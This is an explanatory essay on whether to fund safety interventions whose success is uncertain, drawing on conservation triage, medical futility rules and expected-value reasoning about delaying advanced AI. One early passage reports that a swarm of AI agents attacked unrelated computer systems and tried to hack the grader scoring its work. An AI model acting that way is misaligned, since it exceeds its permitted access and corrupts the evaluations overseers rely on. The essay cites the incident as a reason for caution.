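# Deciding whether to pay for a safety intervention that may prove infeasible

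## Paying now for safety work that may never succeed

A safety intervention is a sacrifice people make to lower the chance of a serious harm. Sometimes they do not know whether the intervention's aim is achievable, so they may make the sacrifice and get no benefit. Conservation agencies face this problem when they fund the rescue of a species that may be past saving, and doctors face it when they consider harsh treatment for a patient who will probably die anyway.

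The main example in AI safety is postponing the development or launch of more advanced AI to give alignment research more time. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Nobody knows how hard alignment is. A delay could avert a disaster if a few more years of research would largely solve the problem, but if no amount of research would, the delay holds back the benefits of AI and leaves the danger about the same.

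Those benefits could be large. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 310 million over five years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent many of these deaths. A delay would be responsible only for the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who might get a more skilled surgeon by waiting but might also die before then.

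By December 2026 the choice has become practical. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reported on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Landymore also reported that the AI developer Anthropic had decided to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

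In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI, a rival developer, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but insists that work on smarter AI must continue. In *Stop!* (2026), Ralston asks developers to halt outright and accepts that this may cause short-term economic pain.

### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Critics often dismiss a safety intervention as infeasible, and the word can cover three different claims.

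One reason safety work might never succeed is that success is impossible in principle. No research programme will produce a perpetual-motion machine, and conceivably no method can make an AI reliably do what people intend once it is far more capable than they are. If so, a fifty-year delay would reduce the eventual risk no more than a one-year delay.

Another is that success is possible but will not come in the time the intervention buys. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that nobody could put a timeline on the breakthroughs alignment needs, so even decades might not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, similarly says that a pause of around five years might cut the risk substantially or might fall short, and concludes that the world should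 prepare to halt for longer. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible in principle could not justify a longer halt as a way to buy research time.

The second claim depends on tractability, meaning how much progress an extra year of effort would bring if success is possible at all. The economist Li Gan observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured this conversion rate. The rate may also change. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

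The remaining claim is that the intervention itself, a delay, may be impossible to bring about or maintain. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need the option to gain more time. They added that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not yet exist.

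Philosophers have tried to say when an obstacle of this sort makes a plan infeasible. In *The feasibility issue*, Nicholas Southwood points out that a plan can be ruinously expensive and still feasible. He also discusses a test he proposed with Geoffrey Brennan, which counts an outcome as feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed on trying. By this test, the Australian government could resettle refugees in Australia even if it doesn't want to, but it could not eradicate recreational drugs even if it tried hard. Likewise, the reluctance of AI companies does not by itself make a delay infeasible. The test has trouble with agents who cannot bring themselves to try, such as a strong swimmer with a paralysing phobia of the jellyfish between him and a drowning man. Competitive pressure may similarly keep companies from trying. Even if each company could do its part,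 it would still be an open question whether all of them could act together.

A passage in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) shows how easily these claims mix. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is a judgement about the intervention and its downsides. He then makes a judgement about alignment, saying that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. We can learn very little about one from evidence about the other. For example, a breakthrough in alignment research would not make a treaty easier to enforce.

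### Weighing the cost against the chance

A plan known to be infeasible can be dropped, but usually people have only a probability that it is infeasible. The standard way to use that probability is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4.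 Similarly, two people can agree on how to rank the outcomes of an AI delay and still disagree about the delay because they differ on how much better or worse those outcomes are.

Success weighting multiplies a safety intervention's benefit by the probability that it works. The intervention is worth funding if the result exceeds its cost, including opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. A conservation textbook from Open Education Alberta gives the example of endangered species, where money spent on an unlikely rescue is not available for other species. Critics reply that funds often cannot be moved between species, so giving up on the hard case would not free money for the others. Delaying AI would mean forgoing earlier medical advances, and perhaps other safety measures that the same political effort could have won.

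In an invented example, a good outcome is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0. Launching advanced AI now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is 70. A five-year delay lowers the value by 5, as much as five extra percentage points of catastrophe risk would. If alignment is tractable, five years of research cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, a gain of 20. If it is not, the risk stays at 30%.

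| | Alignment is tractable | Alignment is not tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 70 | 70 |
| Delay five years | 90 − 5 = 85 | 70 − 5 = 65 |

Let *p* be the probability that alignment is tractable. The delay has an expected value of 65 + 20*p*, and launching has an expected value of 70, so the two are equal at a break-even probability of 25%. Someone who puts tractability at 50% should therefore favour the delay, by 75 to 70, while someone who puts it at 10% should launch, by 70 to 67. The delay can be the better choice even when it will probably achieve nothing. At 40%, for example, its expected value is still higher, by 73 to 70.

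The example assumes that alignment is either tractable or not, and that the delay happens. Suppose instead that alignment has an 80% chance of being possible in principle, that if so there is a 50% chance of enough progress within five years, and that governments have a 60% chance of making the delay hold. Each figure looks fairly hopeful, but the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%, just below break-even. This assumes that a delay that collapses causes as much loss as one that holds. If a collapsed delay caused no loss, the expected loss would fall from 5 to 3, against an expected gain of 4.8, and the attempt would be worth making. But a collapsed delay could also cause more loss than one that holds. Karnofsky feared that a partial pause, with some countries or some kinds of research exempt, might end in a faster and more intense race, which would be worse than no pause.

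The starting risk matters as much as tractability does, and estimates of it vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of when rival states would choose to stop racing, adopts 15%. It cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale, and earlier surveys in which the estimated risk of "bad or extremely bad outcomes" was 31%. That 31% is close to the 30% in the example, but it covers outcomes milder than total catastrophe. At the high end, Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. If the cost stays at 5 and a successful delay removes two-thirds of the risk, as before, the break-even probability is 50% for a starting risk of 15% and 10% for a starting risk of 75%. So two people who agree on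 how tractable alignment is may still disagree about whether to delay.

These probabilities are degrees of belief, or credences, not measured frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces the study of how credences should change with new evidence. Suppose a funder has a 40% credence that alignment is tractable and pays for a research project that has a 60% chance of succeeding if alignment is tractable and a 20% chance if it is not. If the project succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the credence to 0.24/0.36, or about 67%. If it fails, the credence drops to 0.16/0.64, or 25%. One failed project is evidence against tractability, but here it lowers the funder's credence only to the break-even point.

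The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to expected value: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Imprecise probabilities are probably the most troublesome here, because a researcher who estimates tractability at between 10% and 60% can't tell whether it meets a 25% threshold.

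### Scarce money and doubtful rescues

Conservation and medicine have had to work on this problem because they never have enough money to try to save every species or patient. In August 2017 the Australian state of New South Wales listed 917 threatened species, according to *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (2018). The responsible agency had a legal duty to keep all of them from going extinct, but its resources fell far short. Conservationists have argued for more than a century about whether to favour species with better prospects over those that look doomed, as *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* (2021) recounts. Some agencies now practise triage, ranking projects by benefit, chance of success and cost.

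Doctors have long faced a version of this question. *Expensive care?* (2018) traces it to the Hippocratic writings, which included a promise not to treat patients "overmastered by their disease". Doctors now call a treatment futile when they judge it too unlikely to work, or its result too poor, for them to give it. When public budgets are limited, even a treatment with some chance of helping may offer too little expected benefit to justify spending money that could treat other patients. *Ethical failings of CPSO policy and the health care consent act* acknowledges this possibility but notes that there is no agreed way to calculate the benefit.

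Both fields therefore have methods for making this decision, and records of how those methods went wrong. Their lessons must be applied to AI with care, because giving up has a different effect there. In both fields the threat already exists, so a species may die out when an agency abandons it, and a patient usually dies when a hospital stops treatment. Developers of advanced AI create the threat by building the system, so if they give up the project, the hazard never exists unless someone else builds the system. The table above compares only launching now with launching in five years, and in that comparison a low chance of tractability counts in favour of launching now. If never launching is also an option, the same low chance may count in favour of that instead.

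## How conservation agencies weigh cost against the chance of success

Conservation officials who cannot help every species have often favoured popular animals or the species closest to extinction. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009) complained in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species* that even academic advice on setting priorities usually ignored a rescue's cost and chance of success.

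Triage takes both into account. Bottrill and colleagues made a widely cited case for it in *Is conservation triage just smart decision making?* (2008). Vucetich, Nelson and Bruskotter (2017), in *Conservation Triage Falls Short Because Conservation Is Not Like Emergency Medicine*, oppose triage but write its method as a formula:

score = (*S* × *B* × *V*) / *C*

- *S* is the probability that the project reaches its goal.
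- *B* is how much the species gains if the project works, such as the rise in its chance of surviving for a century.
- *V* is how much the species matters compared with others.
- *C* is the cost of the project.

The numerator weights the benefit by the chance of success, and dividing by the cost gives the expected benefit per dollar. *B* has to be the benefit if the project works, because lowering it to allow for failure and then multiplying by *S* counts the same risk twice.

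### Three islands with rats

Suppose that on each of three islands, rats are eating the eggs of a different rare bird. Small Island is flat and uninhabited, so poison bait would probably reach every rat. Farm Island has residents who would need to cooperate. Mountain Island is large and steep, but its bird has no close living relatives, and the agency values it three times as highly as the bird on Small Island. All the figures are invented.

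| Island | *S* | *B* | *V* | *C* ($ million) | Expected benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Farm | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mountain | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Success on Mountain Island would be worth 2.4, almost five times as much as success on Small Island. Its expected benefit is still slightly higher after accounting for the chance of success, at 0.48 compared with 0.45. Mountain Island ranks last because it costs four times as much as Small Island. With $4 million, the agency could attempt Mountain Island alone for an expected benefit of 0.48, or the other two islands for 1.05 and have $1 million left. Mountain Island would rank first only if its chance of success were above 75%.

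Working down the list is a shortcut that can miss the best combination. With $6 million, the agency would fund Small Island and Farm Island but then could not afford Mountain Island, for a total of 1.05. Funding Farm Island and Mountain Island instead would use the whole $6 million and give 1.08.

Projects can also affect one another. In *Prioritisation to prevent extinction*, Wilson, Morales and colleagues (2023) warn that scoring projects without accounting for this leads to inefficient choices. In Australia, for example, controlling only invasive rabbits may lead foxes to eat more native animals, while controlling only foxes may let the rabbits multiply.

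### The score in practice

Joseph and colleagues designed a version of this method for New Zealand, the Project Prioritization Protocol, and tested it on 32 species projects. Sixteen projects could be funded when they valued all species equally, but only 11 when they gave more weight to the species they considered more valuable. An agency cannot use the formula to decide whether helping more valuable species is worth funding five fewer projects. But ranking projects by only species value or only threat status was inefficient and left fewer species under management.

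New South Wales adopted the protocol but dropped the value weights, so *V* was the same for every species. In *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*, James Brazill-Boast and colleagues, most of them from the state's environment agency, describe scoring 368 of the 917 listed species. They left out species that were too poorly known, ranged too widely for work at particular sites, or needed no active help. The remaining species generally faced threats that managers could control with enough money, so many of the most doubtful cases were never ranked.

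Small panels drawn from 262 experts estimated each species' chance of having a viable population in 100 years without the project. Interviewers offered them starting points of 90% for a vulnerable species, 30% for an endangered one and 5% for a critically endangered one. The project's benefit was the difference between the panel's estimate and the species' chance if the project fully succeeded, which the agency put at 95% for all but 22 species. With the starting figures, the benefit is 0.90 for a critically endangered species and 0.05 for a vulnerable one. If both projects were equally likely to work, the one for the critically endangered species could cost 18 times as much and still rank equally. This kind of triage therefore does not automatically direct money away from the species closest to extinction.

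The experts estimated three probabilities for each action in a project. If the action was poisoning predators, they first estimated the chance that managers could go ahead, given that people might live nearby. They then estimated the chance that the poison would reduce the number of predators, and the chance that the threatened species would increase as a result. The agency multiplied the three estimates for each action, then multiplied the results for all the actions to get the project's likelihood of success.

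Multiplying the probabilities lowers the overall chance quickly. An action with a 90% chance of success at each step has a 73% chance overall, and a project with four such actions has a 28% chance. The average for the 368 projects was 27%, and the lowest was about 1 in 80,000.

Some of these figures are probably too low, because the multiplication treats every action as essential. The experts often included extra populations of a species as insurance against fire or disease. These make the species safer, but the calculation counts the work needed to protect them as another way for the project to fail. The score also includes a project's full cost, even though the agency might keep most of the money if the first step failed.

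Brazill-Boast and colleagues then tested how much the ranking depended on uncertain estimates. They asked the experts how confident they were, turned the answers into margins of error, and recalculated the ranking 10,500 times with figures drawn from those margins. The likely range for a project's rank was 60 places wide on average, and 80 places for projects near the middle. The agency therefore sorted the projects into five bands instead of relying on exact ranks.

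A project's score was most sensitive to the estimates of benefit and likelihood of success. On average, changing either by 0.1 moved the score far more than changing the cost by A$1 million. But costs ranged from about A$17,000 to about A$23 million over 50 years. Across the 368 projects, cheap ones tended to score well, while neither benefit nor likelihood of success had a significant relationship with the score. An agency using this ranking would therefore tend to postpone expensive species, including some whose projects were likely to succeed.

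In *Conservation triage or injurious neglect in endangered species recovery* (2016), Leah Gerber found that recovery plans for 1,125 species in the United States needed $1.21 billion a year and received less than a quarter of it. Yet some plans received more than their recommended budget, and the extra money did not necessarily bring better results. Gerber calculated that redirecting only the surplus from "costly yet futile" plans would cover the shortfalls of more than 180 other species.

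This is a mild form of triage, since the expensive plans would keep their recommended budgets. It would also leave most of the problem unsolved, because 180 species are only about 16% of the total. A plan may also look futile because it began too late. Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022) studied why so few species had recovered under the US Endangered Species Act in *Too few, too late*, and pointed to small populations, delays in granting protection and thin funding. A plan with a surplus cannot have failed for lack of funding, but it could have failed because it started late.

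### What happened to the species

It is hard to find out whether triage saves more species. *Evaluating past and future contributions of conservation programs to species recovery* (2025) notes that conservationists commonly judge programmes by money spent or work completed rather than by their effect on species.

Some of the better evidence comes from New South Wales. NSW DCCEEW, the department that now runs the programme, advertises a 400% increase in species under management since 2013. But in *Threatened species and ecological communities* (2024), the Audit Office of New South Wales found that the number of species and ecological communities under management had fallen from 450 in 2018–19 to 364 in 2022–23, after a 25% cut in funding. The department took no action, not even monitoring, for 69% of the species and communities on the state's list. About 428 of those that received no action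 were a high priority.

Among species that did receive help, the department reported that 85% of those it assessed were "on track" to be secure in the wild. The figure was 72% without the species for which managers had missed their targets for controlling threats and had little or no population data. Only 34% had a confirmed positive population response. The department pointed out that a population can take up to ten years to respond, so the 34% may understate the eventual success rate.

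The 85% figure is probably too high. The state's coastal emus, for example, numbered fewer than 100 in 2015 and fewer than 50 in 2023, but the department rated them "on track" in every year from 2019–20 to 2022–23.

The Audit Office called the ranking process robust and found that funding decisions had followed it closely. But the species that were not funded were monitored so little that it is unknown how they fared, or whether a different way of choosing would have saved more species. The results also do not show whether the experts' original estimates were accurate, because the average likelihood of success (27%) and the confirmed response rate (34%) describe different groups of species and use different measures of success.

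There is better evidence that some kinds of rescue work. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* (2025) links improvements in species' status to reintroductions and to the removal of invasive species, particularly on islands. An agency therefore has some reason for optimism about clearing rats from an island, but to estimate *S* it would still need to know how often similar attempts had failed.

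### Objections to triage

Many critics reject the assumption of a fixed budget. In *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage*, David Wiedenfeld and colleagues cite estimates that major conservation programmes worldwide received about US$21.5 billion a year and needed about US$76.1 billion, less than a thousandth of the world economy. Publicity about a species in danger can attract new donors, and protecting its habitat almost always helps other species too. Most declines also take years or decades, which leaves time to raise money. Wiedenfeld and colleagues accept that agencies must decide which species to help first, but they object to leaving some species with no help and want every ranking to have zero extinctions as an explicit goal.

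The New South Wales figures give them some support. Brazill-Boast and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of working down their list:

| Species covered, in order of rank | Cost per year (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 1.82 |
| 300 | 4.94 |
| All 368 | 9.82 |

The last 68 species cost about as much as the other 300. This is the best argument for ranking when money is short, because an agency that started with the expensive species would help far fewer. But it also means a state with about A$5 million a year could have covered the whole list by finding another A$5 million. For comparison, *Conservation genomics within government led conservation planning* (2025) cites an estimate that Australian governments together spent about A$122 million a year on threatened species.

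Ranking would still be useful with a larger budget, because an agency has to start somewhere while it waits for the money. New South Wales already combines a ranking with a more ambitious goal. Its National Parks and Wildlife Service reports that the government has committed to zero extinctions in the state's national parks. The objection does show that a low rank is a poor reason to give up on a species permanently.

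Budgets can also be less flexible than the formula assumes. The New South Wales programme received A$25 million from a state trust for 41 projects to offset the effects of development. The money went to specific species and habitats, in amounts from A$415 for the stinking cryptocarya, a rainforest tree, to almost A$2.8 million for a woodland. The department presumably could not move that money to the species with the best score.

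Bottrill and colleagues had described triage as an unavoidable step in using a limited budget, not as an ethical position. Vucetich and colleagues raise the more philosophical objection that any claim about what people should do to other beings is an ethical claim. By their account, supporters of triage argue that conservation needs vast resources and the resources available are insufficient, so "we" should knowingly give up many conservation goals.

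Whether that follows depends on who "we" are. A charity cannot pay for everything, and an agency usually has to work within the budget politicians set, so both must choose what to fund. A nation can spend more if enough citizens agree. The premises also leave out how much each species is worth. Paramedics agree that every patient's life matters, but citizens disagree deeply about the value of wolves.

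Vucetich and colleagues think that talk of scarcity can hide such disagreements, citing the example of woodland caribou in Alberta, Canada. One analysis estimated that protecting the caribou's habitat from the oil and forestry industries would mean forgoing more than $100 billion, while controlling the wolves that prey on them would cost tens of millions. The province concentrated on wolves. The analysis described Albertans' capacity for conservation as limited, but perhaps they could have protected the habitat and valued oil and timber more.

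This objection is a good reply to the claim that triage involves no ethics. New South Wales still made a value judgement when it dropped the weights, because it treated a fungus and a mammal as equally valuable. But the objection is a much weaker argument against weighting projects by their chance of success. People who disagree about *V* can still agree that a rescue with a 20% chance of working is worth less than the same rescue with a 90% chance. Writing *V* down may even help, as in New Zealand, where anyone could see that the weights reduced the number of projects from 16 to 11.

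The remaining objection is that triage, which is meant to make a conservation budget go further, may shrink that budget. Buckley (2016), in *Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation*, describes conservation as a political game between advocates and opponents. At present, opponents cannot openly call extinctions unimportant. Once a respected conservationist accepts that some species will have to go extinct, developers can argue that the species in their way should be among them. During one government consultation, a mining representative suggested that 10% of Australia's species could go extinct in the interests of mineral production. Buckley concludes that the political damage from triage far outweighs any gain from spending current funds more efficiently, but gives no budget data to support this.

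Wilson and colleagues expect the opposite effect. An agency that has worked out what each level of funding would achieve can tell the public how much more it needs and use that figure to raise money.

New South Wales's history fits neither view perfectly. The programme had about A$8 million for its first few years, then the government committed A$100 million for 2016–21. Brazill-Boast and colleagues call this evidence of the political value of ranking, but they were defending their own programme, and the state had also just passed a new conservation law. In 2021 the government cut the five-year commitment to A$75 million, even though the department had asked for more and was still using its ranking. The earlier increase makes it hard to believe that triage always drives funding down, but we can't tell from one state's budget how large the political effect is, or even whether it raises or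 lowers funding.

### From species to an AI delay

Success weighting carries over fairly easily to delaying AI. The earlier example already multiplied the chance that a delay would hold by the chance of enough progress in alignment. The New South Wales questions suggest one more factor, the chance that developers would then use the results well enough to lower the catastrophe risk.

The New South Wales method also shows how the multiplication can go wrong. Suppose researchers use a delay to pursue two independent approaches to alignment, each with a 50% chance of working, and either would be enough. The chance that at least one works is 75%. Someone who treated both as essential would multiply the probabilities and get 25%.

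The estimates would be much less reliable for AI. When a panel in New South Wales had no experience of an action such as pest control, the agency could ask staff who coordinated that work across the state, but nobody has comparable experience of delaying advanced AI. An agency with hundreds of projects can also expect some successes to make up for its failures, whereas the world may get only one chance at a long delay.

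Ranking is useful only if the delay competes with specific alternatives for the same resource, such as political effort. A government with the time and influence to negotiate only one AI treaty might have to choose between a delay, compulsory safety testing and a system for reporting accidents. It could rank them by estimating how much each would reduce the risk of catastrophe, how likely each was to succeed and how much effort each would take.

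But the main downside of a delay is probably the later arrival of AI's benefits rather than the effort involved. A government that decides against a five-year delay does not gain five years to spend on another safety measure. It could rank the delay against other measures that slow AI down by comparing how much risk each removes per month lost. If there are no such measures, it has to decide whether the delay itself is worthwhile.

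To decide whether a project is worth funding at all, an agency needs to put a price on the benefit, which a ranking doesn't provide. Small Island has the best score of the three islands, but its expected benefit is 0.45 units, so spending $1 million there is worthwhile only if a unit is worth more than about $2.2 million. Mountain Island has the worst score, but it is still worth attempting if a unit is worth more than about $8.3 million. Conservation agencies seldom have to name such a figure, because they can fund projects in ranked order until the money runs out.

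There is no budget to set that cutoff for an AI delay. The earlier example assumed that a five-year delay was as bad as five percentage points of catastrophe risk. If it were as bad as ten points instead, the break-even probability that alignment is tractable would rise from 25% to 50%.

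## When a chance is called too small to pay for

People sometimes reject any option whose chance of working falls below a cut-off, however large its benefit, instead of weighing the doubtful benefit against its cost. A cut-off spares them from putting a price on the benefit. Doctors have argued about cut-offs for decades, because families sometimes demand a treatment that the medical staff think has almost no chance of working.

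### A hundred failures in a row

In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen, who wrote on medical ethics, proposed two grounds for calling a treatment futile. The first was that it had failed in the last 100 cases. The second was that the best it could do was keep a patient permanently unconscious or permanently dependent on intensive care. On either ground, a doctor would have no duty to provide the treatment.

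*Medical Futility* (Jecker, 2007) describes two patients whose doctors doubted the value of treatment for different reasons. A 30-year-old woman had leukaemia that chemotherapy had failed to control and pneumonia that antibiotics had failed to clear. She and her family wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stopped, but her doctors and nurses objected because CPR so rarely helped such patients. In a study of 294 patients at a Boston hospital, none of those with pneumonia, sepsis, acute stroke or cancer that had spread lived to leave the hospital after CPR. The other patient, 85-year-old Helga Wanglie, was on a respirator that succeeded in keeping her alive, but she had no awareness of anything, and her doctors thought it did her no good.

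A treatment that has failed 100 times may still work occasionally. If it works for a proportion *p* of patients, and the cases are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

| True success rate | Chance of 100 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

After 100 failures in a row, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures, so doctors would need to see about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%.

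Suppose 100 hospitals each try a treatment with a true success rate of 2% on 100 patients. About 13 hospitals will see no successes and could call the treatment futile, even though it saves about 200 people across all the hospitals.

Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen set separate thresholds for probability and quality and rejected multiplying the two. Suppose one treatment has a 0.5% chance of giving a young patient 60 more healthy years, and another has a 50% chance of giving two more months at home. The expected gains are about 110 days and one month, so weighting by the chance of success favours the first treatment. Under the 1990 definition, a doctor whose records showed 100 failures of the first treatment could refuse it as futile, but could not refuse the second on that ground. A respirator that was 99% likely to keep an unconscious patient alive for 20 years would also be futile, because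 a high probability can't make up for a result below the quality threshold.

Schneiderman defended the low threshold by telling doctors to remember the denominator. CPR can crack ribs, and if it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of working, 99 patients go through it for nothing for every one who survives. This is a good reason to hesitate over CPR, but it depends on how burdensome the treatment is. If the treatment were a harmless, cheap pill, giving it to 100 patients to save one would be an easy choice. The argument therefore supports comparing the chance with the burden, which doctors who apply a fixed cut-off don't do.

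### Objections to the rule

Many critics thought the definition presented a value judgement as a medical fact. A doctor can know that a treatment works for 2% of patients, but whether a 2% chance is worth the pain depends on what the patient values. Schneiderman agreed that the definition involved values. He wanted a standard most people could reasonably accept, given that certainty is impossible. He also distinguished futility from rationing, which means withholding a treatment that would help because resources are limited. The two are hard to separate at very low success rates, because a treatment that saves two patients in 100 offers each of the 100 a small expected benefit.

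Some critics wanted to call a treatment futile only if it could not produce its physical effect, such as restarting the heart, and they considered this definition value-neutral. Schneiderman replied that choosing a physical effect as the goal is also a value choice, and sometimes a dangerous one. Doctors once gave a hormone called erythropoietin to anaemic patients with cancer or kidney disease to raise their blood counts to normal. It had the intended effect on the blood but led to more strokes, heart attacks and deaths.

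Doctors also disagree about where the threshold should be. *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, a survey of Japanese physicians and laypeople, found wide variation in both groups. Of the physicians, 41% chose to set no threshold, as did 34% of the laypeople, and many respondents commented that the threshold depended on the case. Among laypeople, 27% chose a threshold of 1% or less, compared with 18% of physicians.

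Other writers use higher figures. *Futile Care; Concept Analysis Based on a Hybrid Model* cites a definition under which care is futile if the chance of survival is below 5%. In trauma care, the threshold may be a 90% or 95% likelihood of death, according to *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments*. Care for a patient with an 8% chance of survival would be futile only under the 90% threshold.

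Schneiderman answered that society may prefer longer or shorter odds as the cutoff but has to choose some. Doctors who give up the word "futile" still have to decide when to stop treatment, and they will use standards they keep to themselves. He co-chaired a conference with representatives from 39 California hospitals, most of which had independently written similar definitions of futility. But the participants could not all agree on how to handle futility cases, and a year later few hospitals had changed their policies. Schneiderman was probably right that doctors need some standard, but that doesn't mean the same cutoff should apply to a brutal treatment and a mild one.

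The 100 cases also have to resemble the next patient. The 294 patients in Boston had many different illnesses, so each diagnosis covered only some of them. If 50 of them had pneumonia, for example, and treatment failed in all 50, the true success rate for pneumonia could still be as high as about 6%. Defining the group more narrowly, by age or other illnesses, leaves even fewer cases. Past deaths can also mislead if doctors stopped treating some of those patients early. In 1996 the group behind a futility policy for Houston hospitals compared futility to pornography, which courts recognise without being able to define it, and concluded that patients and diseases vary too much for any general definition.

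Jecker also describes the case of Ryan Nguyen, who was born six weeks early and had kidney failure, a bowel obstruction and brain damage. His doctors in Spokane, Washington, judged further treatment futile. He seemed to need about two years of dialysis and then a kidney transplant, which most of the kidney specialists they consulted considered "virtually impossible to pull off". A doctor in Portland, Oregon, read about the case in the news and agreed to admit him. Ryan came off the ventilator, had bowel surgery, came off dialysis and left the hospital with kidneys working at about three-quarters of normal capacity.

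One survivor doesn't prove that the odds were good. If doctors correctly give 100 patients a 1% chance each, they should expect about one to live. But few babies have probably had Ryan's exact combination of problems, so his doctors were relying more on judgement than on a record of similar cases.

### Who may decide

When doctors and families disagreed, they sometimes went to court, and the courts often sided with the families. A judge let Helga Wanglie's husband, who wanted her kept on a respirator, make decisions for her. In the case of Baby K, a girl born without most of her brain, the hospital wanted permission to stop helping her breathe in emergencies, but the court ruled that federal law on emergency treatment required the hospital to help her. Schneiderman advised hospitals to follow a careful procedure of their own and then act, because American courts tend to be kinder to doctors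 who defend a decision afterwards than to those who ask permission first.

In 2015 five critical-care societies agreed on such a procedure, which Bosslet, Pope and colleagues set out in *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement*. The societies kept the word "futile" for treatment that cannot achieve its intended physical effect, as Kon and colleagues explain. If a treatment might work but the staff still think they should not give it, they should call it "potentially inappropriate" and try to resolve the disagreement in seven steps. *Is ICU treatment inappropriate?* lists among the main recommendations bringing in ethicists and other experts early and having a committee from several disciplines review the case.

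CPR with a 2% chance of success is not futile in this narrow sense. Staff may still think it wrong to give, but they have to argue for that view rather than present it as a medical fact. Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen objected to the change of term and stood by their definition. They had a point, since a committee needs some idea of what makes a treatment inappropriate. The five societies had given examples but no clear definition, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine tried to supply one a year later in *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (2016).

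Texas wrote a dispute procedure into law in 1999, building on the Houston policy. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023), virtually everyone involved was frustrated with the law by 2023, and agreeing on changes took hundreds of hours of negotiation. The amended version, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023), covers patients who cannot make or communicate their own decisions.

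If a doctor in Texas refuses life-sustaining treatment that such a patient's family wants, an ethics or medical committee must review the refusal. The doctor may not sit on the committee, and the hospital must continue treatment during the review. According to the Texas Hospital Association, families now get seven days' notice of the meeting instead of 48 hours, and they can bring a lawyer or another doctor. They are also entitled to written reasons for the decision.

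If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must help look for another hospital that will accept the patient, and it must keep treating the patient for up to 25 days in the meantime. In some cases it must perform a tracheostomy or insert a feeding tube if doing so would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient. A court can allow more time if there is a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or hospital. Once the time runs out, the hospital may stop life-sustaining treatment, but it must continue pain relief and, with some exceptions, food and water.

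The committee has no numerical cut-off. It is also not allowed to judge the patient's quality of life, which seems to exclude much of the second part of the 1990 definition. Among other things, it must consider whether the treatment would cause severe pain that its benefits do not outweigh.

A procedure can end a dispute without showing who was right. The most useful protections in Texas are probably the practical ones, which keep the patient alive while people argue and give doctors elsewhere a chance to disagree, as the doctor in Portland did. Hospitals must also report what happened to each patient, and the state publishes yearly totals. But if a patient dies after a hospital withdraws treatment, the report cannot show whether the patient would otherwise have survived.

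### What a cut-off costs

Conservation agencies like cut-offs because officials who spend public money on projects that fail can expect criticism, and a rule against risky projects is easy to explain. Tulloch, Maloney and colleagues, in *Effect of risk aversion on prioritizing conservation projects*, tested such rules on plans for 700 threatened species in New Zealand, with a budget of NZ$30 million a year. They began with the New Zealand scoring method, which selected 300 species whose projects had an average 61% chance of success.

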